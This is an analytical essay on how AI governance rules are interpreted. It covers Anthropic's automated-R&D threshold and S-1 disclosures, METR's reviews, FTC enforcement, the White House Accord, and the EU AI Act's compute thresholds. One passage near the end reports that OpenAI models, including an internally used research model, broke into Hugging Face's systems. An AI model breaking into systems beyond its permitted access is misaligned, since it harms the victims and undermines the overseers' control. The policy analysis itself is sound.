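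METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, the date Anthropic's report covered. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a separate study of the company's pace up to October, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra read that study alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. With a range that wide, a careful reader could defend either answer under the policy's wording.

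### Expected rather than observed

Anthropic announced its answer in an S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the filing. In late October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

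Anthropic's policy had allowed this route since 2024, when it began to provide for projections. Projections are useful because benchmarks measure only existing models, so they show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. A company that waits for benchmarks will act late. A forecast can trigger precautions before the event that makes them necessary, and no agency or court in the earlier cases managed to act that early.

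Forecasts are harder to check, though. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Outsiders can't work through the reasoning behind Anthropic's published conclusion.

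The determination also makes it unclear whether any existing model counts as "highly capable". Anthropic promises an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses this threshold, but the second route describes the company's overall pace rather than any one model. The day before the determination, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy assigns such "judgment calls" to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee. The answer may not matter much for now, because Anthropic already commissions outside reviews, but it would matter if the company wanted to stop.

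Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, closer tests of its models' behavior, and internal testing good enough to find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it clearly leads its competitors or if all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

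METR's reviews are the main outside check on these judgments, and they have been critical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. For the November reviews, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had done so. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models 113 days after that date, when Anthropic already had newer ones. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have doubled in that time.

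California probably can't enforce this threshold. Anthropic says in a footnote that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and that it covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Unless it made the same promise there, the attorney general would struggle to treat a misreading of the policy as a violation. Investors may have more power, because federal securities law makes companies liable for materially false statements in an S-1. A judge could one day have to decide whether Anthropic described its threshold accurately.

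### Broken promises and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies over promises that no AI law required them to make. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, with separate tests for unfairness and deception.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The commission has often applied this policy to promises about security. In 2020, it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video calls while keeping keys that could unlock them. A developer that advertised a safeguard and then left it out could face a similar allegation.

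The commission's approach to ambiguity is much tougher on companies than OpenAI's reading of its own framework. If a claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous might therefore count against it. It would be harder to show that consumers cared. Few people choose a coding assistant because of a clause about misalignment safeguards, though a business customer might. A general promise that the company tests its models before release might also influence someone's choice.

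A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act even if the company made no promise about it. Under a test Congress added to the act in 1994, the commission must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Weak safeguards could meet that test. If a company's model helped criminals break into bank accounts, the victims could hardly have avoided the injury. The commission would find it harder to show that the benefits do not outweigh the injury if millions of people found the model useful. It would also be difficult to present a catastrophe that has not happened as a likely injury.

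Courts have disagreed about how precise the commission must be. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham three times, the company argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, holding that the statute gave enough notice. Three years later, another appeals court struck down an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonable" security program, because the order did not say what the company had to do. So the commission can punish poor safeguards under a vague statute, but it may have to be specific when it orders better ones. Such an order would be difficult to write for a frontier model and could go out of date within months.

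The commission has begun to examine safety at AI developers. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). The subpoenas do not set out an interpretation of the law, and the commission has not said which practices it might consider unfair or deceptive. The inquiry may still influence companies. Anthropic has said that it could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

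The White House also wants to use section 5 to override some state AI laws. In the December 2025 order on those laws, President Trump gave the commission's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on how section 5 applies to AI models, including when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require a model to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a state can't require a company to deceive its customers. That would have little effect on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. A policy statement is also only guidance, and since *Loper Bright* a federal judge would decide independently whether the commission had read section 5 correctly.

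The FTC may not be free to choose its own interpretation either. In February 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies, including independent ones such as the FTC, not to advance interpretations of the law that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. A new president could reverse the FTC's view of AI safety promises as easily as the FCC reversed its view of broadband.

### The White House Accord

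On September 29, 2026, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

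"Outside auditor" could mean several things. METR is outside Anthropic, but its October review relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Each company will be the first to decide whether a review like that counts as an audit, when it signs a contract with an auditor. The administration can object, and companies that want its goodwill or its contracts will probably listen. But because the commitments are voluntary, an outsider who thinks a company has interpreted them too loosely has no obvious way to sue.

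The FTC could enforce the accord indirectly. If a company publicly claimed to meet the accord but didn't, the commission could call the claim deceptive. It would then have to decide what "outside auditor" means to a reasonable consumer. Given the 2025 order on legal interpretation, the commission would be unlikely to contradict the White House's reading of its own accord.

### Speed and self-interest

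None of the American regulators in the earlier cases could match how fast these companies revise their rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, with gaps of 27 to 43 days. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed clause together with the model it concerned, so it had no interpretation lag. The companies also have information that an agency would need months to get. Anthropic learned partly from readers that its threshold was ambiguous, and published a correction 37 days after the text appeared.

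Some of the revisions may reflect self-interest, though that is harder to measure. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed. It clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed one of its security standards to no longer cover sophisticated insiders in general. It first applied that standard to a model eight days later. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. Each reason may be sound, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sound or just convenient, because the company decides on changes that benefit it.

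Other changes were inconvenient for the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The November determination is harder to classify. It added commitments, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks and commercial reasons to say its research is accelerating.

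The conflict of interest seems most serious when an interpretation lets a company avoid a burden immediately, as OpenAI's did. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so it probably sees more failures than a neutral observer would, but one would expect this pattern given the companies' incentives.

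SB 53 deals with part of the problem by making companies justify material changes to their frameworks. It is less clear whether this duty applies when a company keeps the text and announces a new reading of it. OpenAI described the autonomy condition as a clarification, which may not count as a change. If it doesn't, a company can avoid the duty by writing a vague framework from the start. New York's office may be able to close that gap by regulation after January 1. In California, the attorney general would have to win a lawsuit, or the legislature would have to amend the law.

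## The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models

The European Commission published its interpretation of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models before companies had to comply with them. The Act places duties on every provider of a "general-purpose AI model". The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give information about it to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models also have safety duties. A developer therefore needs to know whether its model is general-purpose, but the Act's definition doesn't give it a way to check.

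Only the European Commission can enforce these duties. On July 18, 2025, fifteen days before they began to apply, it published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines interpret the vague definition so that a developer can apply it with simple arithmetic.

### From "significant generality" to 10^23 operations

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission decided it could not list the tasks, because models and their uses vary too much. It also wanted a test that small developers could apply cheaply. It started from recital 98 in the Act's preamble, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) and has learned from "a large amount of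 data". The recital gives no figure for the data, so the Commission used training compute, which grows roughly in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

Under the resulting indicator, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission treated language as central because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It included image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of content, although it thought they usually had fewer uses than language models.

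The indicator has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold still counts if it is unusually general and capable. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission calls the indicator "not an absolute rule".

The Commission explained the first exception much better than the second. It gave nine examples of models that fall outside the definition, including ones for chess, weather and sound effects, and one that falls inside. None of the ten examples is a model that counts as general-purpose despite using little compute. Such models will become more common as training methods improve, and their developers have to judge for themselves whether the models meet the definition's wording, "significant generality".

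### Counting the operations

For many large language models, a provider can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, or word fragments. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

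One of the European Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

That is three-quarters of the threshold, so the model would not normally count as general-purpose under the indicator. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and this estimate would still be just below 10^23 if it were raised by 30%.

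Another example shows how far the indicator can depart from recital 98. The model has only 600 million parameters, well short of a billion, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training used about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, so it crosses the threshold, while a model with six times as many parameters does not. By the same formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, which is in effect what the Commission took "a large amount of data" to mean.

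Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The Commission used this method for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, and got about 10^23 operations.

The largest developers can tell they are covered without this arithmetic, because their best models use more than a hundred times the threshold. How the Commission decides whether a model is new or a version of an earlier one matters more to them.

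### From draft to publication in 87 days

The AI Office held a public consultation from April 22 to May 22, 2025. The Commission presented a draft to the AI Board, which represents the member states' governments, on June 30 and published the guidelines on July 18. The Commission also took advice from a pool of experts run by its science service, the Joint Research Centre.

The 87 days leave out the time before the consultation. The definition was just as unclear when the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and the interpretation lag measured from that date was 351 days. The Commission also published later than May or June, the timing expected in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*.

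On July 18 the Commission approved only the content of a draft and left formal adoption for later. Its web page for the *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* now has the text in all 24 official EU languages. The delay probably made little practical difference. In a 2011 case involving the phone company Polska Telefonia Cyfrowa, the EU Court of Justice let a Polish regulator rely on Commission guidelines that had never appeared in Polish in the EU's official journal, because those guidelines placed no obligations on individuals.

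The Commission changed a good deal between April and July.

| Question | Consultation draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Outputs covered | Text or images | Text or speech, and images or video from text |
| Effect of meeting the test | A presumption that the provider can rebut | An indication, with exceptions |
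| Further training by the same provider | A new model above about 3 × 10^21 operations | Still the same model |
| When an outside company that modifies a model becomes a provider | Above about 3 × 10^21 operations | Above a third of the original model's training compute |

The Commission arrived at the higher threshold by choosing different examples. In April, the AI Office estimated that three of four models with roughly one to four billion parameters had used less than 10^23 operations. The Commission later dropped two of those three and added six models, all above 10^23. It explained in a footnote that the two dropped models had been trained by non-commercial groups purely for research, so they did not represent what the Act was meant to cover.

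That reasoning is sensible, since the Act applies to commercially supplied models. But the choice of examples largely determined the result, which moved a whole class of small models out of the test. The 3.8-billion-parameter model was also an example in April, when it was far above the proposed threshold.

The change from a presumption to an indication matters more to lawyers. A presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company, which is awkward in a non-binding document. The Commission also removed an example that would have helped developers of coding tools. In April, the AI Office had suggested that a model trained only on code might fall outside the definition because coding was a narrow task. The July text classes code as a kind of text.

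The July text shows signs of haste. In several places, the Commission refers readers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but that paragraph is about enforcement and the explanation is in paragraph 118. The Commission also says that a tool for sharpening images meets the indicator because it "can generate images". That reasoning fits the April test, but the July test requires a model to generate images from text, which such a tool may not do. The mistake doesn't change the outcome, because the tool performs only one task and is therefore outside the definition either way.

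### When an updated model is still the same model

After first training a model, developers usually train it further, compress it, merge it with others or release updates, sometimes every few weeks. If every update counted as a new model, the provider would have to prepare new documents each time. But a provider could use documents written for a weak model to cover a much stronger one if no update counted as new.

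The European Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly. It considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the first stage, when the model acquires its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Commission chose this definition because developers' methods overlap so much that it is hard to say where one model stops and another starts.

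This lets providers update one set of documents instead of writing new ones. But a provider of one of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, starting before release. The provider can't argue that a dangerous version in its laboratory is a separate model from the one it sells.

The definition is more favorable to providers on deadlines. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, and the Commission applied that extension to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A provider could therefore take a model it had pre-trained in early 2025, train it much further, release the result in late 2026 and argue that the 2027 deadline still applies.

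This matters more when more of a model's ability comes from later training. In April 2025, the AI Office wrote that pre-training still accounted for the vast majority of the compute used to develop the most advanced models. It also warned that its focus on pre-training was "especially likely to change". If developers begin to use as much compute for later training as for pre-training, two very different systems could count as one model.

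### The one-third rule

Many companies adapt models made by others. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes one if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

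Suppose training the original model took 2 × 10^24 operations. The limit is a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10^23. A company that modifies the model using 7 × 10^23 operations would normally become a provider, and one that uses 6 × 10^23 would not. Under the April draft, the limit would have been about 3 × 10^21, and both companies would have used roughly 200 times that much.

The Commission made the limit relative so as not to penalize work on large models. Training on the same documents takes about ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. Under a fixed limit, the same adaptation could therefore make a company a provider if it started from a large model but not if it started from a small one. In ordinary further training, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6PD). The number of parameters doesn't change,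 so the company becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

A company that becomes a provider this way usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original was one of the most advanced models, the company takes on the safety duties too. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen such a large modification when assessing the risks.

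The rule is stricter for companies that don't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it. For an ordinary general-purpose model, their limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example above, that is a twentieth of the limit for a company that knows the original model's compute. Original developers who keep their compute secret can therefore make their models less attractive to adapt.

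The July text also seems to leave a gap that the April draft had closed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Another company then modifies the model using 2.5 × 10^24 more, which brings the total above 10^25 but is less than a third of the original. Under the April draft, the AI Office would have presumed that the second company was responsible for systemic risk, because otherwise nobody would have assessed it. The July text omits that provision. The Commission could still argue that the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indicator, but it would have to prove this without a numerical threshold to rely on.

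Nobody seems to have shown that a third is the right fraction. The European Commission based the threshold on an "expectation" that a modification of that size would change a model significantly, and cited no experiments. It conceded that few modifications met the threshold in 2025 and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". So far, the rule has probably mainly reassured the thousands of companies that adapt models on a small scale.

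### What the guidelines bind

The Commission said that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that it would base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider may follow its own reading of "significant generality", but if the Commission disagrees and the Court sides with it, the provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

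The Commission has been able to impose those fines since August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler concluded from the requests that the office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria. A company that had ignored the guidelines because they were voluntary would have found the requests hard to answer.

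Two older judgments help explain how much legal weight such documents have. Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, sought compensation for a hand condition. The Commission had recommended that member states compensate for certain diseases that Belgium's list left out. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable right, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration, especially where they help interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules.

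The AI guidelines are not formally a recommendation, but the reasoning in *Grimaldi* would probably still apply because the guidelines explain a binding law. The case is likely to matter mainly in private disputes. For example, a German court might have to decide whether a supplier broke a contract by failing to provide the documents that the Act requires for a general-purpose model. The judge would have to consider the 10^23 indicator but could reject it.

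*Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) concerned fines that the Commission had imposed on a cartel of companies that made heating pipes. The Commission had set the fines using guidelines it published after much of the misconduct took place. The Court held that the Commission limits its discretion when it publishes rules for its own conduct and announces that it will apply them. If it departs from them without good reason, it may violate the principle of equal treatment or the companies' legitimate expectations.

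A company whose modification used a quarter of the original compute could cite *Dansk Rørindustri* to argue that the Commission must keep to its one-third rule. The argument would be weaker than it was for the fining guidelines, because the Commission called the rule indicative and reserved the right to assess each case individually. The Commission would still have to explain why it had treated this company differently.

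The pipe makers also objected that the Commission had applied its new guidelines to old conduct. The Court rejected this argument, holding that they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise its fines. In the AI guidelines, the Commission warned several times that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. Those warnings make it harder for a company to complain later that a change took it by surprise. But the pipe makers already knew that cartels were illegal, so it is less clear whether the Court would let the Commission use a new interpretation to decide that a company had been a provider all along.

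### Manifest error and American deference

EU courts never adopted a general equivalent of *Chevron*. They decide for themselves what EU legislation means, and the Court of Justice would do the same for "significant generality", with or without guidelines. The 10^23 indicator would have roughly the persuasive weight that an American agency's view has under *Skidmore*.

EU judges defer much more on technical judgments. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), a dispute over whether Microsoft had to share information that would let rival software work with Windows, the EU's lower court held that judges should in principle give complex technical assessments only limited review. They check that the Commission followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and made no "manifest error" (roughly, a mistake serious enough to make its conclusion implausible), but they don't replace its assessment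 with their own.

This is close to the division between law and fact in America since *Loper Bright*, and it leaves the same uncertainty about questions that mix the two. Suppose the Commission decides that a model trained with 5 × 10^22 operations is general-purpose. The meaning of "generality" is a question for the Court, while the model's performance on a set of tests is largely a question for the Commission. Whether that performance amounts to significant generality mixes law and fact, as did whether newsboys were employees.

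Limited judicial review can still be demanding. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a packaging merger, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. In 1991, the Court struck down a Commission decision denying a Munich university duty-free import of an electron microscope. The Commission had relied on experts without the necessary technical knowledge, had not given the university a hearing and had not adequately explained its decision.

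An AI company could raise similar objections about who tested its model, whether the testers understood it, and whether the Commission had answered the company's evidence. The Commission's decision to consult outside experts on how to classify models should help it respond to these objections. The Act also gives the Court full power over fines, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine without finding a manifest error.

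No EU court appears to have interpreted the Act's definition of a general-purpose model yet, and a ruling would take time. Microsoft waited about three and a half years for the lower court's judgment. Tetra Laval used a fast-track procedure and got its first ruling in just under a year, then waited more than two years for the appeal judgment. If the Commission issued a contested decision in early 2027, the first judgment might come in 2028 or as late as 2030. Until then, companies would have to rely mainly on the guidelines.

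### Law without Parliament

Critics have long said that Commission guidance makes law without the legislature. The European Parliament made this complaint in a 2007 resolution on "soft law" (rules that don't formally bind anyone). It warned that such documents could upset the balance between the EU institutions and should not replace legislation.

The AI guidelines partly support this criticism. Under the Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk only by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The 10^23 indicator has no similar safeguard, although it determines who is covered. The Commission raised it tenfold between consulting on the guidelines in spring and publishing them in summer. It showed a draft to the member states' governments through the AI Board, but does not mention showing it to Parliament. The one-third rule has even less basis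 in the Act, since the legislators never chose a fraction or asked anyone else to choose one.

Because the guidelines aren't binding, a company that objects can't easily challenge them in court. For that reason, the Court of Justice refused in 2018 to hear Belgium's complaint about a Commission recommendation on online gambling. It softened the rule in 2021, in a case about European Banking Authority guidelines, by holding that a national court may ask it whether such guidelines are valid. For general-purpose AI, though, the Commission is the only enforcer, so a company would normally have to wait for a decision against it before it could go to court.

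Parliament and the Council wrote the vague definition and, in Article 96 of the Act, told the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the Act, so it goes too far to call the guidelines a power grab. The article's list of specific subjects did not include general-purpose models, but the list was not exhaustive. Someone had to give developers an answer before August 2025, and legislators could not have done it in 87 days. Legislators can also overrule the Commission by changing the Act, and they have shown they are willing to change it. They amended it in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing on the implementation timeline.

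The stronger criticism is that the Commission did not fully explain its decisions. It disclosed in a footnote why it raised the threshold, but not who had asked for the change or what opponents of a higher figure had argued. It also gave no evidence for the one-third fraction. Adding this information would have taken a few pages and let readers judge whether the Commission had followed the evidence or the lobbying.

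### Revision and the problem of internal models

The European Commission promised to review the guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary" in light of practical experience, new technology or rulings by the Court, and it can then amend or withdraw them. It set no date and named no event that would trigger a review, whereas California's Department of Technology must reconsider its definitions every January. As of early December 2026, more than sixteen months after publication, the Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines.

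Much of the guidelines has probably aged well. A model that was general-purpose in 2025 still is, and the 10^23 figure separates small developers from everyone else about as well as it did then. Events have raised more doubts about what the Commission wrote on models that companies use only internally.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later reported that a model it used only for internal research "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers such a model. Most of the Act's duties apply once a provider has placed a model "on the market", and OpenAI had not released this one. Andrš warned that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house.

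The guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A research model that helps to build the next commercial model might be essential in that sense. A developer could reply that it would have built the product anyway, only more slowly. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential in this way, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

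The Commission could settle this by adding an example to the list, which would not require a vote in Parliament and would probably take less than the full 87 days. More than four months after the break-in, it does not appear to have done so, and developers of the most powerful unreleased models still have to decide for themselves what "essential" means.

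## The EU's 10^25 compute threshold for systemic risk

The Commission set the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models and can change it by publishing new guidelines. Parliament and the Council wrote a higher figure, 10^25, into the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider then takes on the Act's safety duties, which include securing the model against theft. The legislators expected the number to become outdated and told the Commission to update it when necessary. As of early December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission does not appear to have updated it.

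### A fixed number and a moving definition

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition is hard to apply without ranking the world's models, so the legislators added the compute presumption as a shortcut.

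The level of capability that counts as "high-impact" changes over time, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations. In paragraph 38 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission wrote that high-impact capabilities do not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities". It expects the level to change as models improve and risks evolve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which was among the most advanced models in 2023. If a company trained an identical model today, the Act would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities, although many newer models are far better.

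A more worrying possibility is that a well-designed model could match the most advanced ones with fewer than 10^25 training operations. On the Commission's reading, such a model carries systemic risk as soon as it has those capabilities, and its provider must comply with the safety duties. But the duty to notify the Commission depends on compute, so the Commission might not find out about the model. In its FAQ, the Commission presents designation as the way to reach models below the threshold, which suggests that it does not expect many providers to come forward on their own.

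The Commission also hasn't said how many models can be among "the most advanced" at once. The phrase could naturally be read to cover three models or thirty.

### How a provider can rebut the presumption

The Act provides three ways to adjust how the threshold applies. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk for its own model, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

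| Route | Who starts it | Time limits | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | The provider, when it notifies the Commission | Two weeks to notify; no deadline for the Commission's answer | The provider can respond to a draft rejection |
| Designation | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | The provider can request a reassessment after six months | The provider |
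| Delegated act | The Commission | Three months for objections, which Parliament or the Council can extend by three | Parliament or the Council can block it |

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Notification is usually due before training starts. Companies have to reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. They must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they arrived at it.

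The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider should support this with benchmark results, or forecast results if the model doesn't exist yet. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a powerful model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing.

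Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The guidelines set no deadline for any of this. The safety duties apply in the meantime and end on the day the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. A provider therefore can't delay its duties by filing a weak argument, but a provider whose model poses no systemic risk must still run a full safety program until the Commission answers. The provider must also notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

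The Commission compares a notified model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the model exceeds 10^25. Each year, the provider of a new model at 2 × 10^25 should therefore find it easier to argue against classifying it as a systemic risk. If the Commission routinely accepted such arguments, it would in effect raise the threshold without formally amending it.

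Older models might not benefit, because providers have to present their arguments with the notification. The guidelines describe no way to lift the safety duties later from a model that was advanced at notification but has since fallen behind. Such a model could remain subject to those duties while a new model with the same abilities avoided them.

### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel is a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. An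 alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model, but ignoring one would be awkward if the risk later materialized.

A designated provider takes on the safety duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

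At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about threefold in six months, so a model that was exceptional when the Commission designated it could be ordinary by the first reassessment. Being overtaken would presumably count as a new reason, since the Commission accepts that the required level of capability changes over time. Designated models therefore have a way to lose their systemic-risk status that models above the threshold seem to lack.

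The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold as posing systemic risk if the provider failed to notify the Commission. The provider's duties then date back to when the model first qualified, and the Commission can fine the provider for the failure to notify.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation under either procedure by early December 2026. Designation is suited to an occasional unexpected model, such as one from a small developer that has found a much cheaper training method. It would be slow for dozens of models, because the Commission has to build a separate case for each.

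### Changing the number by delegated act

To change the threshold for everyone, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, after consulting experts from the member states. It then notifies Parliament and the Council, which can object to the act but not rewrite it. The act enters into force if neither objects within three months, or sooner if both say they won't object. Either can extend the period by another three months.

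The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restates the rules on the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power lasts five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either of them can also revoke it at any time. The law made more than forty numbered amendments to the Act but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, so Parliament and the Council didn't use this opportunity to change the threshold themselves.

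Article 51 says that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's guidelines describe this as a power, while its published answers say it "must" adjust the number. The difference would matter if someone sued the Commission for doing nothing. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. Article 51 sets no deadline. It leaves the Commission to decide when an amendment is necessary, and a court would probably hesitate to overrule it on a technical question.

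### Dozens of models over the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thinks fell short but can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 must be higher. Epoch AI also counts models built on the same training run only once.

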